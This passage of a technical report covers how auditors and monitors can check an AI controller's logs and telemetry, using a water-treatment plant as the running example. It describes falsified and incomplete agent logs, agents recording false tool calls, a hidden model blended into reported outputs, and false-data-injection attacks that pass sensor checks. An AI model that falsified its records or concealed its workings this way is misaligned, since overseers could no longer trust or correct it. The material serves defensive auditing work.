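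Better memory encryption would address the cause. Chuang and colleagues note that an earlier form of SGX, on personal computers, did not use deterministic encryption. Intel changed the design to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. It has told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. Its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode that gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops WireTap or TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026, and proposes that organisations endorse the machines they control.

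### Purpose-built governance hardware

Some researchers want hardware that can prove how it is used, even when its owner is a hostile state. In *Part II*, the technical part of a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor that monitors the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering by someone with physical control of the hardware. The design would also be open source, so that outsiders could check the vendor's honesty by looking for backdoors.

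An enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough to verify what a chip did in the past, because a party that wants to cheat secretly will avoid leaving such evidence. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Otherwise, a party that no longer minds being caught could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the makers start work. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also consider adding components to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card. This would be faster, but the added parts may be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

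Ansari's taxonomy suggests that most such hardware is still far from ready. It covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules. Those deployable now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, inspections and export controls. The taxonomy rates attestation based on commercial TEEs as near-term. It rates flexHEGs, and attestation that could resist a state in possession of the chip, as requiring research and development, which means they are plausible but have no working prototypes.

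### What an attestation is worth against each adversary

| Adversary | Value of a valid quote | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hostile, only a mistake such as loading the wrong model file | High | Reference values may be out of date |
| An outsider on the network | High | Redirected connections and software flaws |
| The AI system itself | High if the recorder and firmware are sound | The AI may exploit a flaw after the software has loaded |
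| An administrator of the host with no physical access | Fairly high on updated machines | Attacks such as Fabricked |
| A data-centre employee with brief physical access | Moderate, and dependent on the guards | Memory attacks |
| An operator with the server in its own building | Low without outside control of the hardware | The operator can steal a key and sign anything |
| The chip maker, or a state that can compel it | Very low | The maker's certificate is the root of trust |

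A quote from a rented cloud server therefore gives the regulator useful evidence of which model set the dose at 02:14. A quote from the server in the pump house adds little to the company's statement unless the regulator has sealed that server, registered its processor and sent someone to check the seal.

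## How can an auditor tell that nothing was left out of the log?

Suppose the regulator has sealed the waterworks' server and its attestation is in order. The AI controller's log for 02:00 to 02:30 holds 31 dosing commands, one a minute, all close to 480 grams an hour. Every signature verifies, and the log matches the regulator's checkpoints. But the pump drive, the electronics that run the pump's motor, separately counts the commands it accepts, and it counted 33 in the same half hour.

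Hash chains, Merkle proofs and checkpoints protect only the entries that the recorder has written, and it never recorded the two extra commands. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows from an international auditing standard under which financial auditors check separately that the recorded events happened and that the books include every event.

### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

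Zhao defines a claim about an AI agent as auditable only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our controller doses safely" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four. The waterworks could instead claim that its AI controller sent no pump command above 600 grams an hour, the limit in version 3 of its dosing policy, between 02:00 and 02:30. It could name the controller's log and the pump drive's records as the evidence.

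The claim that the controller never sent a command above the limit is contradicted if the records establish that it did. The claim is supported if every recorded command was within the limit and there is evidence that the records include every command the controller sent. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

### One log, two possible nights

Zhao proves that the controller's own log can never support the claim that nothing was left out, however well the company protects the log. The proof depends on two assumptions about who writes the records.

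- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out actions, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

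Two different versions of the night could produce the same log, including its signatures. In the first, the controller sent 31 commands of about 480 grams an hour. In the second, it sent the same 31 and also a command for 4,800, which the harness left out of the log. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

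Sending the regulator checkpoints, even every second, does not change this, because checkpoints commit only to the entries that the audited party submits. More generally, the independent records that the auditor reads cannot support the claim if the controller could always have sent one more forbidden command without changing them.

The same applies to approvals. Suppose policy requires an engineer to approve each dose above 600 grams an hour. If only the harness records approvals, the log looks the same whether the engineer approved the dose or the harness recorded an approval that never happened. An independent record has to show that a person approved that particular dose.

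Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. One authenticated command for 4,800 grams an hour contradicts the waterworks' claim even if the rest of the night's records have disappeared, whereas supporting the claim takes evidence about every command. Refutation is harder when the violation is something missing, such as an approval. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. One email has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. That email contradicts the claim because the server that issues approvals has a complete log for the period, with no matching approval. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed.

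The assumption that an agent never records an action it did not take does not always hold, since agents in the Hugging Face incident recorded false tool calls. The impossibility result is still valid, because an agent that can also invent entries makes the log even less reliable. But to refute a claim, an auditor then needs independent evidence that the forbidden action took place, because the agent's own entry might be false.

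Whether the second assumption holds depends on who is relying on the record. The control room can treat a gateway run by the plant's engineers as independent of the AI, but a regulator investigating the company can't, because the same managers are responsible for both. Zhao also notes that an independent record is necessary but not always sufficient, since the controller may be able to bypass it.

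### What an outside ledger catches

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They then built an independent record for coding agents and measured how well it exposes a false log.

They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, loses log entries even when no one is attacking it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records looked complete and orderly but lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, mostly for this reason or because the harness rejected one of a call's arguments.

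The team collects its ledger at two points outside the harness. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and other software logs each program that starts and each file that changes on the machine where the agent works. A comparison program splits the harness's record into units, such as one message or one tool call, and checks them against the ledger. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission by the harness, while one found only in the harness's record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

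In the first test, the team altered the aider harness so that it falsified its record while running. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph falsely reporting that every test had passed. Aider's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote. Comparing the records with the ledger exposed all 28 as false. This test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified, and they went on to harder ones.

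| Test | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged for added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Harness falsifies its record as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions named in advance |
| Three harnesses with another company's model, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

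The false alarms in the second test arose because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the proxy. For example, a harness has no reason to send the output of a run's last tool call back to the model. The team wrote exemptions for such text, but added some of them after reading the records they applied to, so the figure of 1 in 115 looks better than it should. The third test is better evidence because the team settled every rule before the runs began.

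In the third test, the check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, and all the missing material was tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In the fourth test, it flagged 6 of 28 unaltered records from one harness, which had shortened long files when saving them. An auditor would therefore have to investigate each discrepancy before suspecting anyone.

Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the altered records in one set and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, the same AI reader rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

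The outside ledger has weaknesses too. Dai and colleagues gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add one undetected false entry to each of 100 records. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the model had produced the sentence at some point. After a one-line change that let each genuine statement match only one entry, the program caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised a few more false alarms. The gap would matter at the waterworks, where most log entries look nearly the same and a repeated "480 grams an hour" is easy to miss.

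A harness can also give the model false results. In 11 runs, an altered harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the proxy logged the false result. The other half of the ledger exposed the change in all 11 runs because it had recorded the test program's failure code. Similarly, if a harness at the waterworks changed a chlorine reading from 0.1 to 0.5 before passing it on, a record of the model's traffic would contain the false reading, and the regulator would need the reading from the sensor's own line.

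The ledger can be trusted only if its operator is honest, because whoever runs it can rewrite it. The team relied on the model provider's stored copies to guard against a dishonest operator. These matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in the third test, but in the fourth the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a controller that runs for months. Delay should be less of an obstacle, since the proxy added about a thousandth of a second to each call.

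### Where a second record can sit

The waterworks could place an independent record at any of four points between the model and the water.

| Place | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between harness and model | Every prompt and reply | A command that the harness sends without asking the model |
| Tool gateway, between harness and pumps | Each command with its rate and sender | A command that reaches the pump by another route |
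| Plant network | Traffic between machines, including unexpected senders | The content of encrypted messages, and commands from the pump's own control panel |
| Actuator, here the pump drive | Every command the pump accepts | Why the model or an engineer chose the dose |

A record at the pump is the hardest to bypass, because a command must reach the pump to have any effect. But it contains little information about the cause, so investigators would also want the model gateway's record. That record is evidence of completeness only if nothing can bypass the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this in their later tests by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and they observed no outside connections in the 84 runs of the third test.

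An auditor can also measure the effects of the commands. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments and combines logs of tool calls and resource use with snapshots of the environment before and after each run. The waterworks could similarly weigh its chlorine tank at the start and end of the half hour. At 480 grams an hour, the pump should use 240 grams in that time. If the two extra commands each raised the rate to 4,800 grams an hour for 50 seconds, they would each have added 60 grams, and the tank would be 360 grams lighter. The two weights show only the net change, so they would reveal the extra chlorine but not when it entered the water.

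### Reconciling 31 commands with 33

The auditor should first rule out ordinary explanations. If the two clocks differ by a minute or two, the pump's half hour may include commands whose timestamps in the log fall outside it. The network may also have delivered a command twice, and the pump counted it both times.

The auditor next matches individual commands by number, time and rate, checking the log against the pump's record and the record against the log. Comparing only the totals would miss an omission offset by an invented entry. METR searched the transcripts for the source of each sampled message but did not check in the other direction, so its search could reveal missing actions but not invented ones.

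*Auditable Agents* (2026) offers two measures for the result. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. If the controller sent both extra commands, the rate here is 31 out of 33, or 94%. Record fidelity measures whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that says "pump command sent" without the rate counts towards coverage but is of little use. An auditor can't calculate coverage from the log alone, because the total number of actions, 33 in this case, has to come from another source.

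The pump's bare count also has poor fidelity. Suppose the pump drive also keeps a list showing commands for 4,800 grams an hour at 02:14:10 and 02:15:10. These commands may or may not contradict the company's claim about the AI controller, depending on what else the records contain.

| Evidence | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the controller's signed log | Undecidable | It cannot reveal a command that the harness never entered |
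| The log and the pump's count of 33 | Undecidable | The count gives neither the rate nor the sender |
| The pump's list, with both extra commands from an account that the controller shares with engineers | Undecidable | An engineer may have sent them |
| The pump's list, with either extra command signed by a key that only the controller can use | Contradicted | One command above the limit is enough |
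| A different list, in which the two extra entries are repeat deliveries of logged commands and everything else matches | Supported, if no command can reach the pump without appearing on the list | The records account for every command, and all are within the limit |

Zhao describes a similar case in which the mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed log shows only three. An auditor can't determine whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used its account. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message. The waterworks can avoid the problem by giving the controller its own account, as CISA advises.

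If the company had instead claimed that no command above 600 grams an hour reached the pump, the two entries would contradict it regardless of who sent the commands. This is the claim that matters to people drinking the water, and the control room should act on a breach without waiting to find out who was responsible.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and marked gaps

For events that have no second record, it helps if the log at least marks its known gaps. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a telemetry system that does this. Each source numbers its records consecutively and sends them in signed, chained batches to a collector, which rejects a batch if the one before it is missing. The source also periodically reports how many records it has had to drop, and the collector sends signed checkpoints to separate storage.

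Each stretch of the log that someone reads comes with one of four labels: complete, truncated, tampered or gap. The label matters most when a search finds nothing. A search for commands above 600 grams an hour may come back empty because there were none or because ten minutes of data never arrived, and an ordinary log doesn't show which.

He and Yu tested this with AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud services. They asked the agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was having problems. Agents with ordinary logs wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases, while agents with the labelled log never did. In 30 further trials, they deliberately dropped data, and the system labelled the log "gap" 28 times and "truncated" twice.

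The label "complete" has a narrow meaning. He and Yu prove that if the label is "complete" and the search finds nothing, then trusted recording software observed and accepted no such event. The proof does not cover events that the application never passed to the recorder, or sources that an attacker has compromised. If a harness left out two pump commands and numbered the other 31 consecutively, the label would still be "complete". A control room screen should therefore state what the label covers, for example "complete for commands sent through the harness".

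Heartbeats can rule out a crash as the reason for a quiet period, but a running recorder may still have missed an event.

Numbers are much more useful when the receiving device issues them. The pump drive could return a signed, numbered receipt for every command it accepts, and the company could require the harness to log each receipt. The 33 commands would have receipts 1,001 to 1,033, and the controller's log would lack 1,016 and 1,018. From that log alone, a regulator could see that two commands were missing and roughly when the pump accepted them. The harness could not hide the gaps by renumbering the receipts, because it can't forge the pump's signature.

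### The unreported second model

A log can also be complete and accurate but describe the wrong system. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, considers companies whose models keep learning in use. If reporting a change triggers a new review, and perhaps a halt, a company has a reason to change the model without reporting it. One way is to run two models, a reported one whose telemetry goes to the reviewers and a hidden one that the company updates freely. The output that customers receive can be a blend of the two:

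y = λ · f(x; Mₐ) + (1 − λ) · f(x; Mᵣ)

Here x is the input, Mᵣ is the reported model, Mₐ is the hidden model, and λ is the hidden model's share. Suppose the reported model at the waterworks chooses 480 grams of chlorine an hour, the hidden model chooses 380 to save chlorine, and λ is one half. The pump receives 430. The reported model did run and choose 480, so its log is correct in every detail.

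Comparing the log with the pump's list would expose this blend, because the rates differ. But the company could log 430 as the audited model's answer, and then the two records would agree. Rerunning the audited model may not reveal the false entry, since its answers can vary between runs.

Nagaraj's remedy is to run the model inside a TEE, which signs every output together with the hash of the model's weights and the time. The hidden model then has nowhere to run. Outside the TEE, it can't produce a valid signature. Inside, the TEE measures its weights and includes them in the record that the reviewers receive. The proof depends on three conditions:

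- The TEE is sound, so nobody can extract its key and it correctly measures the weights in use.
- Reviewers reject every unsigned output.
- Nobody changes an output between the TEE and the person or machine that uses it.

Because of the first condition, a server in the company's own pump house needs the regulator's seal. Nagaraj thinks the third condition is the most likely to fail in practice, because a company can run the approved model in the TEE and alter its answers afterwards, and every signature on the original answers will still verify.

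The waterworks can enforce the second and third conditions better than most users of AI. The local controller that drives the pumps can refuse any command unless the approved model's signature covers the exact rate. The blended 430 would fail this check because the TEE signed 480. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a website usually has no such check between the model and the screen.

Even then, a hidden model could influence the answer by changing the audited model's prompt. If it added "aim for 430", the TEE would correctly sign the 430 that came back. The signature therefore has to cover the prompt as well as the answer, and someone has to check where the prompt came from.

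Nagaraj also recommends testing the outputs that users receive. The regulator would record how the approved model answers a set of inputs, and later compare those answers with the working system's. The inputs must stay secret, because a company that recognised them could send them to the approved model and everything else to the hidden one. But Nagaraj proves that any test with limited sensitivity leaves some changes to the weights undetectable, so a hidden model that nearly always agrees with the approved one could pass.

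## Can a monitor still work when some of its telemetry is false?

Operators at a water treatment plant may have to decide within a minute how much chlorine to add, so they can't wait for an auditor to compare logs. If some readings are false, the operators and their software have to work out the state of the plant from the rest. Whether they can depends on how many sensors are wrong and how the measured quantities are related.

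### Three flow meters

Suppose the waterworks has three flow meters on the same pipe, and a meter is always exactly right unless someone has tampered with it. The true flow is 400 cubic metres an hour. An intruder makes one meter report 250, so the screen shows 400, 400 and 250. If staff know that at most one reading is false, the flow must be 400, because a flow of 250 would mean that two readings were false.

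Now the intruder takes over a second meter and the screen shows 400, 250 and 250. Anyone who still assumes that at most one meter is false will conclude that the flow is 250. At the usual 1.2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre, the pumps would add 300 grams an hour instead of 480, and the water would get about 60% of the chlorine it needs.

In general, n sensors that measure the same quantity can tolerate s false ones only if

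n ≥ 2s + 1

If an intruder can falsify up to s sensors that measure the same quantity, a monitor needs at least 2s + 1 of them to identify the true value. With fewer, the intruder can split the sensors into two groups of at most s, one reporting 400 and the other 250. Either group could be the false one, so no method can tell which value is true. With 2s + 1 sensors, at least s + 1 accurate sensors agree and at most s report a false value, so the majority is correct. A monitor therefore needs three sensors to tolerate one false sensor, and five to tolerate two.

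Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. As long as one meter is accurate, any false value will disagree with it, so three meters can reveal a problem even when two are false. If staff see readings of 400, 250 and 250 and up to two meters could be false, they know that something is wrong but not what the flow is.

Real meters never agree exactly, so plants often use the median, the middle reading. If no more than s of 2s + 1 meters give false readings, the median lies between the lowest and highest correct readings. An average can fall outside that range. If two meters read 400 and a third falsely reads 4,000, the average is 1,600 but the median is still 400.

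### Sensors that measure different things

Few plants have five copies of every sensor, but they can also use the physical relations between different quantities. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how much this helps. They describe the plant with two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

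Here x(t) lists the quantities that describe the plant at time t, A determines how they change from one moment to the next, and C gives what each sensor should read. The intruder adds e(t) to the readings, which is zero for sensors the intruder has not tampered with and can be anything for the others. Adding known control commands to the first equation does not change the result.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a monitor can recover the true state from T rounds of readings, despite any q false sensors, exactly when every nonzero z satisfies

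|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

The vector z is the difference between two states of the plant, and supp is the set of sensors that read differently in the two states. The condition therefore requires any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the T rounds. When n sensors all measure one quantity, all n read differently, and the condition becomes n > 2q, the same rule as before.

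Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the requirement in terms of observability. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its sensor readings over time. It tolerates s false sensors if and only if it stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. So no system can guarantee that its state is recoverable once half or more of its sensors are false.

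Suppose a storage tank at the waterworks is filling at a constant rate with its outlet closed. Three level sensors show the volume of water, and two meters show the inflow. The level sensors also reveal the inflow, since the volume rises at that rate. With these five sensors, staff can work out both the volume and the inflow when any one sensor is false, but not always when two are. Two states with the same inflow but volumes that differ by 50 cubic metres would produce the same readings on both inflow meters. Only the three level sensors can tell those states apart, and tolerating two false sensors would take at least five. An intruder who controls two level sensors can add 50 cubic metres to both readings. The readings still rise at the right rate, and staff can't tell whether those two sensors are wrong or the third is. They can still work out the inflow, because all five sensors carry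 information about it.

Fawzi and colleagues show that, for almost all choices of A and C, a monitor can tolerate just under half of its sensors being false, which is the maximum possible. The tank is an exception because its inflow meters give no information about the starting volume, and real plants have many such gaps. Engineers therefore have to check their own plant, but the straightforward method can require a test for every possible subset of sensors, or about a trillion tests for 40 sensors.

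Software is also slow to recover the state if it searches for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that instead minimises the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and the estimated state, although it may tolerate fewer false sensors. For three meters on one pipe, this method gives the median of their readings.

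These guarantees assume that the engineers' model of the plant is right and that the same sensors stay false throughout the T rounds. Fawzi and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, which is reasonable for a few minutes of readings. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out that exact recovery under this condition also requires that there be no noise. With noise, a monitor can at best get close to the true state, and an intruder can hide small changes within the normal error.

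### False readings that agree

Electricity grid operators have checked meters against each other for decades. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meters, calculates what each meter should have read, and raises an alarm if the actual readings differ too much from the calculated ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes a way to defeat this check.

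Their model of the readings is

z = Hx + e

where x now holds the n unknown quantities, z the m meter readings, H the known physical relations between them, and e the ordinary measurement errors. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W contains these weights. The alarm sounds if the size of the residual, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold τ.

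Suppose an intruder adds Hc to the readings, where c is any set of errors the intruder wants in the estimate. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels out. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The estimate has moved by exactly c, and if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too.

Suppose the flow at the waterworks, 400 cubic metres an hour, splits between two filter beds. There is a meter on each branch and a third on the main pipe, all equally accurate. The two branch readings should add up to the main one, and an alarm sounds if their sum differs from it by more than 10 cubic metres an hour.

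| Readings | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Main pipe | Mismatch | Estimated branch flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 251 | 150 | 400 | 1 | 250.7 and 149.7 |
| One false meter | 351 | 150 | 400 | 101 | 317.3 and 116.3 |
| Two false meters that agree | 351 | 150 | 500 | 1 | 350.7 and 149.7 |

In the last row the intruder chose c = (100, 0), so Hc adds 100 to the readings for both the first branch and the main pipe. The mismatch is still 1, the same small error that was there before the attack. A controller that sets the dose from the main meter would add 600 grams of chlorine an hour, which is 25% too much but still within the company's dosing limit.

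The check catches a single false meter, but we can't tell from a mismatch of 101 which of the three is wrong. This follows from the same counting as before. If the smallest undetectable attack must change d meters, the check can detect up to d − 1 false meters but can identify them only if there are fewer than d/2. Here d is 2. For three meters on one pipe, d is 3, so the check can detect two false meters or identify one.

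In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that an intruder who controls more than m − n meters can always build such an attack. With three meters and two unknown flows, any two meters are enough. Large grids have many more spare meters, but an intruder often needs to control only a few meters. In a simulated 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. An intruder can also hide a smaller error within the mismatch that the alarm tolerates, such as the 10 cubic metres at the waterworks.

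Liu and colleagues acknowledge practical limits to this attack. The intruder has to know H, which changes whenever the grid's layout does, and has to reach meters that are often in guarded buildings. Experienced staff might also notice something odd. A waterworks has less of this protection, because its pipes rarely change and anyone with the plant drawings can work out that the flows in two branches add up to the flow in the main pipe.

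Their proof covers a simplified, linear model of the grid. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual checks can still miss false readings in the full nonlinear model if the readings obey the physical relations between the meters. Xiao and Weng conclude that grids need other defences as well.

One defence is to protect enough meters to determine the state on their own. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient for detecting the attack in the linear model. At the waterworks, protecting two meters would be enough, because the intruder could then change only the third, and the sum would no longer match. Signed readings from two meters with separate keys may therefore be more useful than a more sophisticated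 check on all three, provided the intruder can't compromise the meters themselves.

### A secret signal in the dose

Replayed readings also pass a consistency check, because they are real readings that were recorded at the same time. Stuxnet used this method to hide its attack. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a test for it in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands, and a monitor looks for the effect in the sensor readings. The signal acts like a nonce that passes through the physical process, so old readings won't show the effect of the current signal. Later work calls this dynamic watermarking.

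Suppose that every minute the waterworks randomly adds 24 grams an hour to the usual 480, or subtracts 24. At a flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, this moves the chlorine level by 0.06 milligrams per litre. If wₜ is +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease, an honest chlorine reading is roughly

yₜ = 0.5 + 0.06wₜ + vₜ

where vₜ is the sensor's random error, typically about 0.05. The error in any one reading can hide the signal, so the monitor averages wₜ(yₜ − 0.5) over many minutes. For an honest sensor, this average settles near 0.06. For last night's readings it settles near zero, because they have no connection with tonight's random choices. After an hour, a monitor that raises an alarm below 0.03 would miss only about one replay in 700 and would almost never suspect an honest sensor.

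This test runs all the time, whether or not there is an intruder. The dose is therefore always 5% too high or too low, although the average stays right, and the pumps change speed every minute. Halving the signal to 12 grams an hour would more than double the time needed for the same miss rate. The calculation also assumes that each change reaches the sensor within the minute. In a real plant, water mixes in tanks on the way, so the controller would have to hold each change for longer. The test could then take many hours, and a tenfold overdose would reach customers before the test raised an alarm.

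The test also has blind spots:

- An intruder who can read the commands can add the right 0.06 to each false reading. In an attack like Stuxnet, the infected controller sends the commands and also reports the readings. The random signal would have to enter beyond it, for example in the pump drive, and a separate device would have to check for it.
- A sensor that always reads 0.3 too high still shows the signal. The simple average can't reveal this fixed error, so the monitor needs further checks on the rest of the reading.
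- Sensors that the chlorine dose doesn't affect remain untested. The river flow meter reads the same whatever the pumps do.

However, the signal would reveal the film that holds the chlorine sensor's reading at 0.5. The sensor stops responding to the dose, so the average falls to zero even without an attack.

### Sensors that fail together

The rule n ≥ 2s + 1 depends on how many sensors give false readings, and one event can make several do so at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power. When a fault in something they share makes several components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

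Suppose each of the three flow meters is wrong on 1% of days. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong on about 0.03% of days. Now suppose that a tenth of each meter's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a bad software update. The figure rises to about 0.12%, four times as high. Two more meters of the same type would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all five wrong on 0.1% of days.

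These percentages apply only to accidents, because an intruder chooses what to attack. If one password opens all three meters, breaking into three is as easy as breaking into one. The plant should therefore count all the sensors that one fault or one stolen password could affect as a single sensor.

| What the flow meters share | How they become wrong together | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
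| Supplier and software | One flaw or bad update affects every meter | Meters from two or more makers with different software |
| Network | An intruder on one switch rewrites all the readings | A direct wire from at least one meter to the control room |
| Calibration | A technician sets all three against the same faulty reference | Different references on different dates |
| Power | One voltage fault disturbs every meter | A battery or separate supply for at least one meter |

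Buying meters from two makers doesn't guarantee that the meters are independent, because both may use the same chip or software library. The plant's operators have to ask the suppliers what is inside the meters, and the suppliers don't always know.

Sensors that work on different physical principles usually share fewer weaknesses. Staff can, for example, use the weight of the chlorine tank to check the chlorine sensor as well as the log. If the sensor reads 0.5 as usual but the scale under the tank shows a loss of 80 grams a minute instead of 8, staff know that the sensor, the scale or the pump needs attention. An intruder who wants to hide an overdose would have to falsify the weight as well as the chlorine reading. The scale adds little if its readings pass through the same infected controller as the sensor's, because the intruder can then make the two sets of readings agree, as in the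 attack on the grid meters.

### Timing signals from an untrusted GPU

The waterworks' regulator may also want a cross-check on the server that runs the AI controller. If the server's owner could have falsified both its logs and its attestation, the regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on either. Computing takes time and memory, and both are hard to fake. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell how busy a GPU is by giving it work and timing the answers.

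They consider four situations. In the first and hardest, neither the GPU nor the computer around it is trustworthy. In the second, the computer has a trusted execution environment but the GPU does not. In the third, both use the maker's confidential computing mode. In the fourth, the computer is trusted and the GPU is not. They focus on the first because a method that needs no trusted hardware could also be useful in the other three.

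Three of the tests keep the GPU busy with calculations. In the first, it solves puzzles that require trying many inputs. In the second, it performs a long series of steps in order, and in the third, it multiplies large matrices, as language models do. The answers arrive later if another program is using the same parts of the GPU. On an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU, running a language model at the same time slowed the puzzle test, and a 7-billion-parameter model slowed it more than a 1.1-billion-parameter one. On the more powerful H100, larger models also slowed the matrix test more.

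The fourth test measures memory. The challenger fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments sends a nonce and asks for a hash that depends on both the nonce and the data. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. In 550 measurements with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the team found a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between data kept on the GPU and data moved off it. A 72-billion-parameter model needed so much memory that part of the challenge data no longer fit, and answers to the challenge became visibly slower.

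The three calculating tests use power continuously and slow the GPU's real work. The memory test has almost no effect on speed or power, because in the experiments it ran at random intervals of up to two minutes. However, it takes up most of the GPU's memory, which could help the waterworks by leaving little room for a hidden model. If a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, the approved model uses 15 and the challenge data fill 60, a hidden model has only 5 gigabytes left on that GPU.

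Monfared and colleagues call their results heuristic indicators and do not claim that they prove what a GPU is doing. They did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden workload. With one memory challenge a minute on average, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce more than one false alarm a day. They also leave open how well the tests would work against an owner who adapts to them.

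A slow answer also has several innocent explanations, including a busy network or the approved model's normal workload. And even a reliable measurement would not identify the model. The team's method for recognising hardware, which uses tiny rounding differences, can distinguish types of GPU but not two GPUs of the same type. A company could therefore pass the memory test on one H100 and run its hidden model on a second. The regulator can use unusual timings as a reason to inspect the server, but normal timings are weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

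### Continue, restrict, hand over or stop

When staff doubt the telemetry, they can let the AI controller continue, restrict what it may do, hand control to a person, or stop the process. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that no single response is always safe. A robot that stops while balancing or carrying a load can fall or drop the load, so the right response may be to move the robot gradually to the least risky state available. Switching off the chlorine pumps while water keeps flowing can also be unsafe.

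A monitor can reasonably keep running when its remaining sensors are enough to determine the correct value. If one of three independent flow meters disagrees with the other two, the controller can use the median while a technician checks the meter that disagrees. The plant should set a time limit for the repair, because if a second meter fails, the controller will have no way to tell which reading is correct.

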